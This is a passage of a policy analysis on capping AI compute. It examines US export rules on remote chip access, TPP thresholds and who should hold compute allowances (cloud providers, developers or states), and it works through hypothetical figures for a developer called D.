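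The main exclusion is for computing that covered companies use only in commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A data centre needs no licence for this computing as long as someone reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from what it describes as a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so a generous reading of the exclusion could exempt a lot of compute from licensing.

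The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, with an exception for American companies that meet the reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as well, with a narrower exception for preapproved firms.

### Adding up 12 million TPP

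An operator adds up the TPP of all the chips it makes available to covered companies. The National Law Review gives approximate TPP figures for common chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The total includes chips in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if the links between them are purely digital. Suppose an operator outside the United States supplies covered companies with 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, so the operator doesn't need a licence if the sites work separately. If they are linked, it needs one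 because the total is 12.7 million.

It is less clear how to treat several small customers. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", whereas WilmerHale says the Bureau counts the access that covered companies receive. If 20 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 50 H100s in the same data centre, each would have access to only 0.8 million TPP, but together they would have 15.8 million. The operator would need a licence if it had to add up their access.

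A data centre below 12 million TPP can still need a licence. The Bureau now reads an older rule as applying when a covered company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total compute. A site with 400 H100s could therefore need a licence if one Chinese customer used 250 of them.

### Ninety days for existing data centres

Data centres that were already supplying covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Chips already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

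Operators have a lot to find out in that time. An operator may know that its customer is a Singapore company but not that the company resells access to the chips to a Chinese lab. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), an operator's existing contracts may not entitle it to this information or protect it if it has to stop the service. The firm advises operators to work out how much revenue they could lose. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving covered companies on separate systems, so that the Bureau won't treat all their sites as one.

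Even the rule's transition terms have gaps. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a 90-day licence would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify. The Bureau will review applications case by case. ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau expects about a hundred more applications a year and notes that the Bureau has often been slow.

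### Can export law reach a rented chip?

Lawyers question whether the Bureau has the authority to impose all of this. The Bureau advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau reasoned that a cloud provider exports nothing because it sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

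The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud access but that Congress hasn't passed. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that the Bureau thought it needed a new law, which makes its decision to act without one harder to defend.

In response, the Bureau can argue that it is regulating chips, not a service. American export rules can still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. When its owner switches it to a prohibited use, the Bureau treats the change as a transfer within the foreign country, which requires a licence. The Bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

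This argument seems stronger for new sales than for old ones. A supplier that ships chips to a data centre for a Chinese lab is exporting them, and governments commonly restrict what buyers may do with exports. If a Malaysian operator has owned its chips for two years and then signs a Chinese customer, that is hardly a transfer, because the chips stay in the same racks and still belong to the same company.

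The Bureau also claims that some past rentals were illegal. Since October 2023, its rules have restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. It now says that this covered chips in other countries if their main remote user was a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about earlier deployments "contestable". In guidance from May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for firms with Chinese parents, but did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop activities that complied with its rules. Operators could reasonably cite this guidance if the Bureau tried to punish them for past rentals.

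### A limit on certain customers, not a cap

The rule limits how much compute certain customers can get from one data centre or linked group without a licence, but unlike a compute cap, it doesn't limit total compute. Nobody adds up the access a customer gets elsewhere, so a Chinese company could rent 757 H100s in each of 20 large, unlinked data centres, or 15,140 in all, without any of them providing it with more than 12 million TPP. The Bureau can license any amount above that threshold, and customers from other countries can use as much as they like.

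The rule also doesn't account for how long chips are rented, because TPP measures speed. A covered company that rents 757 H100s all year gets 6.6 million chip-hours without crossing the threshold. One that rents 10,000 for a day gets only 240,000, but its provider needs a licence. Under a cap on chip-hours, the first company would need more than 27 times as many allowances as the second.

The rule's text also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there were never exported. A Chinese company could therefore move its work from Johor to Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

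The rule could still have a large effect. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In its model, blocking each additional 10 percentage points of this rented compute would put China's frontier compute just over a month further behind by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls its compute estimates illustrative, and it doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

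### Reaching foreign clouds through their chip suppliers

The most useful part of the rule for a compute cap is how it puts pressure on foreign operators. The United States can't easily fine a Malaysian company with no American assets, but it can stop that company from buying more Nvidia chips. A government with a cap could use the same threat to cover the 25,000 H100-equivalents that D rents abroad. It would let suppliers sell only to foreign clouds that agreed to report their chip-hours and surrender allowances for them. The chips D rents would require 219 million allowances a year.

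This would require more than the November rule, under which a supplier has to find out who a data centre's customers are and whether they cross a threshold. Under a cap, the foreign cloud would have to provide an accurate total every year, long after the supplier had been paid. The supplier would also be a poor inspector, because it wants to sell that cloud more chips. The regulator would need its own right to audit the cloud as a condition of the sale.

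The threat works best on an operator that is growing or has to replace its chips soon. If D's foreign cloud replaced a fifth of its chips each year and lost access to new ones, it would still have 80% of its capacity after one year. After three years it would have 40%, unless it kept old chips running longer or bought from Huawei.

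## AI developers as holders

If AI developers hold the allowances, each one permits a developer to use one chip-hour for a stated purpose: training a model, doing internal research or serving customers. The developer surrenders allowances for all the compute it uses, whoever owns the chips and wherever they are. Developer D would therefore need allowances for all 876 million of its chip-hours.

The case for having developers hold the allowances is that they know what their compute is used for, while cloud providers and chip makers such as Nvidia mostly don't. Some uses are more dangerous than others, and a government that wants those uses to cost more would have to charge the developer.

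### Whether risk depends on use

A FLOP that a leading developer uses for research is not interchangeable with one that a start-up uses, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever someone emits it, as Calero points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026).

Pricing the difference is much harder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls the compute used in training "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because it roughly predicts a model's capabilities, which in turn roughly predict harm. The main attraction of using training compute is that regulators can measure it. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that risk also comes from the compute used to run a model and from its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A high rate for training and a low rate for serving could therefore undercharge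 a firm that runs a dangerous model on a huge scale. The paper proposes regulating large developers as businesses instead of regulating their models one by one.

Charging by risk requires D to declare how it uses its chips, and the regulator must be able to punish D if the declaration is false, but D doesn't have to hold the allowances. D could declare to its cloud provider that half of its rented chips do research, and the provider could surrender allowances at the research rate and add the cost to D's bill. Making D the holder is simpler, because the firm that makes the declaration also pays for the allowances, and one account covers all its clouds and its own machines.

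### What developers use compute for

Developers use compute for research and internal work as well as for training models and serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers took at most 27%, and serving free users took the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users.

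The training run that produces a finished model accounts for a small part of a developer's R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never release. The estimates have wide margins of error and measure spending, not FLOP.

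A cap that counted only final training runs could miss growth in a developer's R&D compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Under such a cap, OpenAI would have needed fewer allowances for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even as that spending grew by about 80%.

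### Four proposals for developers

Four proposals from 2026 would place duties on developers, but each would limit a different thing.

| Proposal | What it limits | What developers must do | How a regulator would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph, February | Total compute for "high-stakes" training runs | Surrender tradable permits, weighted by risk | Independent evaluations and random audits |
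| Bornstein and Bedi, January | Compute for serving models | Surrender tradable allowances that they receive free | Not explained, beyond harsh penalties |
| Calero, June | Each company's yearly R&D compute, and the size of any training run | Stay below the limits and pay a rising tax | Companies' internal records, compared with their total compute |
| AI Futures Project, August | The share of a company's compute left for improving its models | Devote minimum shares to outside customers and safety research | Auditors inside the company, whistleblowers and publication |

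Only Christoph proposes both a fixed total and developers as holders. Under his scheme, a regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, based on their size and other signs of capability. The scheme excludes ordinary research, so it would cover a small part of what developers do. He acknowledges that developers might split their work to keep each run below the threshold.

Bornstein and Bedi exempt training from their cap because they fear that capping it would damage research. The exemption fits their main aims, which are to save energy and help smaller companies compete. But a developer could respond by moving chips from serving models to training them, which is the opposite of what a government worried about dangerous new models would want.

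Calero targets R&D compute because developers discover better algorithms through R&D. He would set a hard limit on each company's yearly R&D compute, tax use just below the limit at a rising rate, and cap individual training runs as a backstop. A company could earn a higher R&D limit by getting approval for a safety case, a structured argument that its work is acceptably safe. Because the main limit applies to each company separately, total R&D compute could still grow as new companies entered. Calero isn't certain that slowing AI down is desirable, and offers the plan for a government that has decided to do it.

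In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. D would have 43.8 million chip-hours for this work, compared with about 438 million if it split its compute as OpenAI did in 2025.

But these are shares of whatever compute D has. If its fleet grew tenfold, 5% would again come to 438 million chip-hours. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, so growth could undo even a severe restriction quite quickly. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure models' capabilities and adjust the shares, which could compensate for growth. A cap would limit total compute, but it wouldn't protect safety research from cuts. A government could combine a cap with required shares.

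### Risk weights for Developer D

A risk weight is the number of allowances a developer must surrender per chip-hour. The weight can depend on what the compute is used for, how safe the developer is, or both. Suppose developer D uses half its compute to serve customers and half for R&D, and final training runs take a tenth of the R&D compute. A government sets the following weights, which are invented for this example.

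| Purpose | Chip-hours | Weight | Allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 438 million | 0.5 | 219 million |
| Internal research | 394.2 million | 1.5 | 591.3 million |
| Final training runs | 43.8 million | 3 | 131.4 million |
| Total | 876 million | – | 941.7 million |

Christoph would adjust each developer's requirement based on independent evaluations of its safeguards and the risk of people misusing its models. If D earned a multiplier of 0.8, its requirement would fall by 188.3 million allowances. At a hypothetical price of $1.00 per allowance, D would save money overall if the safeguards that earned it the multiplier cost less than $188 million a year.

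The incentive is much weaker if the scheme covers only high-stakes training runs, as Christoph proposes. If D needed one allowance for each of its 43.8 million chip-hours of final training, the same multiplier would save it less than $9 million. Allowances might cost far more than $1.00 each if they covered so little compute, but a scheme that excludes most of a developer's R&D also loses most of its influence over the developer's safety spending.

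Weights also mean that the cap no longer fixes total compute. If a government issues 131 billion allowances and every developer's multiplier falls from 1 to 0.8, developers can use about 164 billion chip-hours, a quarter more. That may be acceptable if their models really have become safer. To hold total compute steady, the government would have to issue fewer allowances, and a developer would then gain only by being safer than its rivals.

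The evaluators would have a lot of power, since raising D's multiplier from 0.8 to 1.2 would cost it another $377 million a year. Christoph compares risk weights to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and admits those rules also involve trade-offs between measurement, gaming and enforcement. The AI Futures Project warns companies would press risk assessors to call their AI safe, and a hostile government could use subjective ratings to punish a company it disliked. A plain allowance for every chip-hour is cruder but harder to abuse.

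### Calero's argument against trading

Calero thinks cap-and-trade is less suitable for AI than for carbon because some uses of compute are riskier than others. Suppose a start-up that runs a translation service sells 100 million allowances to D, which uses them for research on its most advanced models. Total compute stays the same, but the risk probably rises. Calero also notes that the firms willing to pay most for compute may be the ones doing the most dangerous work. If so, trading would regularly shift allowances to more dangerous uses.

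Risk weights are a partial answer. At the weights above, the start-up would have used the 100 million allowances for 200 million chip-hours of serving, but D can use them for only 66.7 million chip-hours of research. The trade therefore reduces total compute and leaves weighted use unchanged.

A single weight for research works only if each chip-hour of research adds about the same risk. If a developer becomes much more dangerous once it gathers enough research compute in one place, its last chip-hour should have a far higher weight than its first. Calero's limit on each company deals with this problem more directly. A government could add such a limit to a trading scheme, so his objection is stronger against unrestricted trading than against trading in general.

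### Bornstein and Bedi's model

Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to show that allowances make developers use less compute. A firm uses x FLOP a year. Its models perform better when it uses more, so it suffers a loss of x^(-k) that shrinks as x grows, where k is a positive constant. Each FLOP also costs a. Without allowances, the firm chooses x to maximise:

−x^(-k) − ax

The best choice is the point where one more FLOP improves performance by exactly as much as it costs, so kx^(-(k+1)) = a. Rearranging gives:

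x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now the firm receives enough free allowances for F FLOP and can buy or sell more at a price of b each. If it uses x, it sells F − x, or buys the difference if x is larger than F. It therefore maximises:

−x^(-k) − ax + b(F − x)

Each FLOP now costs a + b, because the firm either buys an allowance for it or gives up the chance to sell one. The best choice becomes:

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

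Since b is positive, the firm uses less compute than before. The free allocation F does not appear in the answer, so a firm with a large allocation uses exactly as much compute as an identical firm with a small one. The allocation only determines how many allowances the firm sells or buys. This result about free allowances is sound, and it also means that Bornstein and Bedi have shown the effect of a price. A tax of b per FLOP would have the same effect.

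They treat b as given, fixing it at 0.01 in one set of calculations and at the square root of a in another. Under a real cap, the price depends on how many allowances exist. Every allowance one firm buys must also come from another firm, but their model doesn't require this.

The missing step is to find the price at which purchases equal sales. If all firms are identical, they all want to do the same thing, so none of them can trade. Each must use exactly its own allocation, which means x* = F. Substituting F for x* and solving for b gives:

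b = kF^(-(k+1)) − a

The following table uses k = 1 and a = 1, so each firm would use 1 unit without a cap. The second and third columns show what happens if the price is assumed to be 1.

| Cap per firm (F) | Use at an assumed price of 1 | What every firm tries to do | Price that enforces the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | Buy 0.21 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | Buy 0.01 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | Sell 0.19 | 0.23 |
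| 1.0 | 0.71 | Sell 0.29 | 0 |

With a cap of 0.5, every firm tries to buy allowances and nobody sells. If firms could get all the allowances they wanted, total use would exceed the cap by 41%. A price of 3 removes the excess demand. A cap above 1 would have no effect, so allowances would be worthless. When firms differ, the price still has to rise until their total use equals the number of allowances.

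The correction also changes who gains. Bornstein and Bedi find that cap-and-trade can leave a company better off if it receives enough free allowances. One company can gain by selling allowances to others, but not every company can gain at once, because the sellers' income comes from the buyers. Identical firms have nothing to sell each other and are all worse off than without the cap. Their losses aren't an argument against a cap, because its benefits are supposed to go to everyone else.

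### An allocation that grows with use

A bigger problem is that the number of allowances in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme isn't fixed. They would calculate each firm's allocation as:

A = O × B × C

O is the firm's output, which the paper defines as the FLOP it uses. B is an efficiency benchmark in watts per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. The allowances are for power, so a firm with allowance A that needs E watts per FLOP can perform A/E operations, or O × C × B/E.

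Suppose D is exactly as efficient as the benchmark and C is 1. D's allocation then permits as many FLOP as it already uses. If D doubles its use, its next allocation also doubles. If every firm doubles its use, the total allocation doubles too.

Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to become stricter each year as firms improve, and they argue that this will reduce total FLOP. But if the benchmark (B) and every firm's power use per FLOP (E) both fall by 20%, B/E stays the same, so the allowances permit as many FLOP as before. Using less power per FLOP serves the goal of saving energy, but the scheme limits neither total power nor total compute.

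This free allocation, like any based on recent use, also weakens the incentive to use less compute. The model doesn't capture this because it treats F as fixed. The paper mentions the EU's two-year rolling average as a way to measure output. Under that method, one extra FLOP uses up one of D's allowances this year but raises D's average by half a FLOP in each of the next two years, so D would get the allowance back in two halves. If prices stayed steady, D's only lasting loss would come from the delay.

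A regulator could repair the scheme by setting the total first and using the formula only to divide it, but D could still increase its share by using more compute.

### Reports that only the developer can check

An allowance for a stated purpose depends on the developer reporting that purpose accurately. Cloud bills can confirm how many chip-hours D rented, but not whether it used them for research or to serve customers. Under the weights above, D would save $100 million by reporting that 100 million chip-hours of research were used to serve customers.

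Developers' accounts may not show how much compute goes to each use. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving. The same chip might be used to serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. A regulator would need records of individual jobs and a standard rule for dividing shared machines' compute between uses.

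It would also need a rule for the compute that cloud companies use to run a developer's model for their own customers. Anthropic has paid for the compute behind such sales, while OpenAI did not before 2026. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this compute could change these developers' compute figures by around 10–25%. For a firm like D, that would be 88 million to 219 million chip-hours. The cloud company seems the more natural holder for those hours, since the developer may be unable to move them to its own research.

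Calero suggests a rough check that compares a company's reported R&D compute with its total compute minus what it uses for serving. D's total would have to include rented chips, because D owns only 15% of the chips it uses. The check fails if D exaggerates how much compute it uses for serving. An auditor could estimate the compute needed to serve paying customers from records of what they bought, but would have to rely more on D's own logs for free users.

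### When purposes blur

Even an honest developer may not know whether to classify some of its computing as training or as serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is updated based on the results. Much of this training consists of generating answers, which is also what the model does for customers. Producing artificial data for the next model also looks like serving customers.

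Calero's general rule is to count computing as R&D if the company controls or pays for it and the results help its R&D. That would cover the computing used to generate most synthetic data, including data bought through another company's service. But if a developer's finance department uses its latest model to prepare accounts and researchers later study the logs, the same computing serves both accounting and R&D.

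Serving outside customers can also help a developer train its models. The AI Futures Project describes how an outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the developer. To stop this, it would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. The ban on training on customers' data would also block an ordinary way of improving models.

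The line between safety research and other research is no clearer. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project would require developers to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, instead of expecting regulators to draw the line. A company that used safety compute to improve its products would then be sharing the improvement with competitors. The minimum share of compute for safety would start at 5% and rise to about 25% if the rule worked.

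Researchers might avoid testing a company's best models if publishing the results would reveal how those models work. The AI Futures Project would allow some secrecy, with auditors deciding individual cases. In estimating the effects of its plan, it assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would.

All this suggests using as few categories as possible. A single rate for all compute avoids the problem but removes the main reason for choosing developers as holders. A reasonable compromise might be a lower rate for compute that serves verified outside customers and a higher rate for everything else. A developer would have to prove that its compute qualified for the lower rate, and doubtful cases would count at the higher rate by default.

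### Splitting companies and copying leaders

Under a plain cap, a developer gains nothing by splitting into several companies, just as it gains nothing by splitting its work among clouds. It can gain if the rules are stricter for large firms. Suppose a simplified version of Calero's plan exempts a company's first 200 million chip-hours of R&D, taxes the rest at $1.00 each and sets a hard limit of 500 million. D pays $238 million on its 438 million chip-hours. If it splits its R&D equally between two subsidiaries, each pays $19 million, and their combined limit is 1 billion chip-hours.

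Calero recognises this and wants regulators to add up the compute used by related companies. Common ownership is fairly easy to find. Harder cases are an independent laboratory that does research only for D, or a joint venture in which D has a 30% stake. The law would have to look at who pays for the research and who gets the results.

A threshold that exempts small firms creates another difficulty, since some can make substantial progress by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. At the prices they assume, $141 million would buy 47 million to 94 million chip-hours, so an exemption for R&D below 100 million chip-hours would cover MiniMax. They cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models. A cap that restrained only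 the leaders would narrow their lead, as Calero warns, although followers would also have less to copy if the leaders slowed.

A duty on only the five largest developers would also leave out most of the world's compute, since they use at most about two fifths of it.

### Developers abroad

A developer in the country with the cap can't avoid the duty to hold allowances by renting chips abroad, but a foreign rival with no business there can. Bornstein and Bedi worry that developers would also relocate, and propose free allowances to discourage this. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped advancing, China would take about a year to catch up, which limits how long a strict American scheme could last without Chinese participation.

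Governments could bring some foreign developers into the scheme by controlling their access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments let a company gather large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight, including giving notice before major training runs and reporting on data-centre use. Belfield expected this to involve only five to ten companies. Governments could also make holding allowances a condition, though this would have little effect on a developer that could buy enough chips from Huawei.

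### Hoarding and new developers

Large developers could hoard allowances to hold back rivals, just as Nvidia could if chip designers held them. In Bornstein and Bedi's corrected model, an allowance costs 1.04 when there are ten identical firms with k = 1, a = 1 and a cap of 0.7 each. If someone buys a tenth of all the allowances and leaves them unused, the average available to each firm falls to 0.63 and the price rises 46%, to 1.52.

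A developer that hoards allowances has to pay for the ones it doesn't use, and hoarding also raises the price of any others it needs. Hoarding therefore makes sense only if weakening competitors is worth more than these costs. The model can't show whether it is, because it doesn't include competition between developers. A rich company racing a smaller one might well decide that hoarding is worth the cost.

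Hoarding allowances is hard to distinguish from planning ahead, because developers must book much of their compute years in advance, before they know how much customers will want. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion in Anthropic agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. A developer with commitments that large has a good reason to buy allowances early.

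A regulator could limit a developer's allowances to what it used last year plus what it needs for chips under firm contract. It could also make unused allowances expire after a year or two, which would limit the value of a stockpile. Bornstein and Bedi suggest giving fewer free allowances to companies that behave like monopolists, but someone would have to prove the behaviour first, and a start-up might run out of money by then.

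They also expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling spare allowances. That income would be small under their formula, because the allocation depends on use. Suppose D and a start-up a hundredth of its size both need 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark. Each receives allowances for 25% more FLOP than it uses, so the start-up has only a hundredth as many to sell as D. Large developers may also get the newest and most efficient chips first, which would make them the main sellers.

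Exempting small developers would help more, but how much depends on how the exemption treats those that outgrow it. Suppose the exemption ends at 50 million chip-hours and a start-up uses 51 million. It pays $51 million if it has to surrender allowances for every chip-hour, but only $1 million if it needs them just for the excess. The second rule is much fairer to a growing firm, but it gives every large developer a reason to create subsidiaries that each claim the exemption. A government could instead reserve some allowances at each auction for new developers and forbid those developers to resell them. The ban would stop a start-up from buying allowances at the reserved price and passing them straight to D.

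## Dividing the duty between states and firms

A government can split the duty between different kinds of firm. For example, developers could surrender the allowances while cloud providers report how much compute each developer used. Under an international cap, states could hold the allowances before any firm does.

### States as the first holders

Suppose a group of countries caps yearly compute use at 131 billion chip-hours. An international body gives each country a share of the allowances, and each government auctions its share to firms or gives it to them for free. At the end of the year, firms surrender allowances to their government, which surrenders them to the international body. Refrigerant controls already have these two layers, since the Montreal Protocol binds countries and the EU's quotas bind firms. Plan A also has countries agree on limits and then auction permits.

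A government and its firms must each cover their own shortfall. Suppose Country A receives 40 billion allowances, sells 38 billion to its firms and keeps 2 billion in reserve. If its firms use 41 billion chip-hours, they are 3 billion allowances short, but the government is only 1 billion short because it can use its reserve. Even if it fined the firms, the government would still have to buy 1 billion allowances from another country or surrender them later.

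Making a state responsible for its firms' compute use gives it a reason to catch cheating, but only if other countries can measure its total. If Country A's firms hide 3 billion chip-hours and foreign inspectors are likely to find them, the government will want to find them first and penalize the firms. If nobody abroad is likely to notice, the government gains by ignoring the cheating, because its AI industry gets 3 billion chip-hours without using any allowances.

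Countries also have to agree who surrenders allowances for compute that crosses a border. Developer D, the hypothetical firm from earlier sections, uses 219 million chip-hours a year on chips it rents abroad. If D's home country counts everything its developers use, and the cloud provider's country counts everything its data centres supply, D and the provider will both surrender allowances for those hours. If D's home country counts only what its data centres supply, and the provider's country counts only what its developers use, neither firm will surrender allowances for them.

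Counting compute by location is easier to enforce, since the host country's government can inspect the data centre. Malaysia would then need allowances for the compute that Chinese companies use in Johor. It could recover the cost from the data centres, but it would want a larger share of the allowances than its own AI industry needs.

### Reporting compute and owing allowances

Within a country, two firms can share the duty to report compute use while only one is liable for missing allowances. Suppose D has to surrender allowances for the 525.6 million chip-hours it rents at home, but surrenders only 500 million. If its cloud provider only has to report D's use, the provider's duty ends once it files an accurate record, and D alone owes the missing 25.6 million. If the provider is liable too, the regulator can demand the missing allowances from either firm. At the invented price of $1.00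 per allowance used earlier, the provider could have to pay $25.6 million for D's failure.

A provider that already sends D an invoice can file a second report with little extra work. Shared liability is a greater burden, because the provider has to judge whether D will pay, and has to protect itself in case D doesn't.

### Charging D twice, or not at all

A badly written law could require allowances from "anyone who supplies or uses" compute. The cloud provider supplies D's 60,000 domestic chips and D uses them, so both firms might surrender allowances for them, or neither might because each assumes the other will.

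| What the firms do | Cloud surrenders | D surrenders | Allowances for 525.6 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both surrender | 525.6 million | 525.6 million | 1,051.2 million |
| Each relies on the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the named holder surrenders | 525.6 million or 0 | 0 or 525.6 million | 525.6 million |

These mistakes also change how much compute the cap allows. If 60% of all compute were rented and every rented hour needed two allowances, 131 billion allowances would cover about 82 billion chip-hours (131 / 1.6). If rented hours needed none, the same allowances could cover up to 328 billion (131 / 0.4), assuming firms had enough chips.

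Double charging would also favour companies that own their chips. Google would surrender one allowance for an hour on its own TPU, while D and its cloud would surrender two between them for an equivalent hour. D would notice and complain, but neither D nor its cloud has a reason to complain about an hour for which nobody surrenders an allowance. A regulator should therefore worry more about such gaps than about double charging.

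### One named holder and a matching record

The simplest remedy is for the law to name one holder for each chip-hour and make the other firm file a matching record. Income tax often works this way. The employee owes the tax, and the employer separately reports the employee's wages to the tax office.

Suppose the law requires D to hold the allowances. The cloud provider reports that D used 525.6 million chip-hours, but D reports 500 million. The regulator asks both firms for their bills. Until they resolve the discrepancy, D has to surrender allowances for the higher figure, so it can't gain by prolonging the dispute.

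Comparing the two reports won't reveal hours missing from both. The regulator can prevent such omissions by starting with the data centre's total chip-hours. A provider with 100,000 chips has to account for 876 million chip-hours a year. It can assign hours to customers who have allowance accounts or prove that chips were idle and unreserved. It must surrender allowances for the rest itself.

A cloud provider and an AI developer can agree to report the same false figure for the developer's compute use. For example, a provider that owns part of the developer might record some of that use as idle time, and the developer's report would match. The regulator therefore needs some evidence that neither firm controls, such as the power company's meter readings.

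### Joint liability with a credit

Alternatively, the law could make both firms liable for the same chip-hours and give each one credit for allowances that the other has surrendered:

Remaining debt = chip-hours − allowances from the cloud − allowances from D

If D surrenders 400 million allowances, 125.6 million remain due, and the regulator can collect them from either firm. Once the balance reaches zero, neither firm owes any more.

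The credit must be tied to particular chip-hours. Suppose D rents 30,000 chips from each of two clouds and uses 262.8 million chip-hours on each. If D surrenders 262.8 million allowances and shows the same receipt to both clouds, each will think D has covered its use there, although half of D's total use is uncovered. A central registry could prevent this by assigning each surrendered allowance to one provider's account.

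Joint liability helps most when a developer goes bankrupt. If D alone owed the allowances and went bankrupt in December, the regulator might recover very little for the year of compute D had already used. Under joint liability, the cloud would have to cover the debt, so it would want D to surrender allowances monthly. At $1.00 per allowance, that would cut the cloud's maximum loss from $525.6 million to about $44 million. The cloud might also demand a deposit. Large developers could probably negotiate, but a start-up with little cash might not get the chips at all.

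A single holder with matching records is the better default, because each firm knows what it owes. Joint liability makes more sense for developers that are likely to go bankrupt or that have no assets in the country. Even then, the law should require the regulator to pursue the developer first, because otherwise each firm may wait for the other to pay.

### Country quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

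In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips exporters could send to most countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main limits as numbers of "advanced GPUs", meaning AI chips of that time.

| Buyer | Limit | Did the chips count against the country's quota? |
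|---|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | None | No quota |
| Small orders elsewhere | About 1,700 GPUs | No |
| Larger orders without special approval | 50,000 GPUs per country in total, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the US | Yes |
| "National" approved operator | 320,000 GPUs over two years | No |
| "Universal" approved operator | 7% of its worldwide capacity per country | No |

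Universal operators had to be based in the United States or a close ally. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in those countries, and American operators had to keep at least half in the United States.

Each quota applied to a country, but the American government placed the duties on exporters and approved operators. Foreign governments had no allowances to distribute or surrender. BIS counted each licensed shipment against the quota of the receiving country. If D's foreign cloud were in a country with the basic quota and had no special approval, its 25,000 chips would have used up half of that quota, even though D is based elsewhere.

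BIS avoided counting approved operators twice. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that a company's new chips stopped counting against the country's quota once the company became an approved operator with its own allocation. BIS also recognised that different firms might own the building, own the chips, provide security and use the computing power. The owner of the chips had to apply for approval. If the owner couldn't certify everything itself, it had to identify the other firms, and BIS could require written assurances from them. This is much like an allowance system in which other firms' records support a named holder.

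The rule was less clear about rented compute. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, warns cloud providers that help foreign companies train the most advanced closed models. Such a provider was supposed to ask whether its customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider could apply for the licence or tell the customer to apply. A provider that did neither might have aided a violation. But after a provider sent its customer a notice, each could assume that the other would apply.

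The quotas also didn't cap a country's total compute, because they limited one route by which chips could enter and left many chips uncounted. Thirty unrelated buyers could each have had 1,700 GPUs without using any of the country's basic quota. Together they would have had 51,000, more than the whole quota. Two national operators could have added 640,000.

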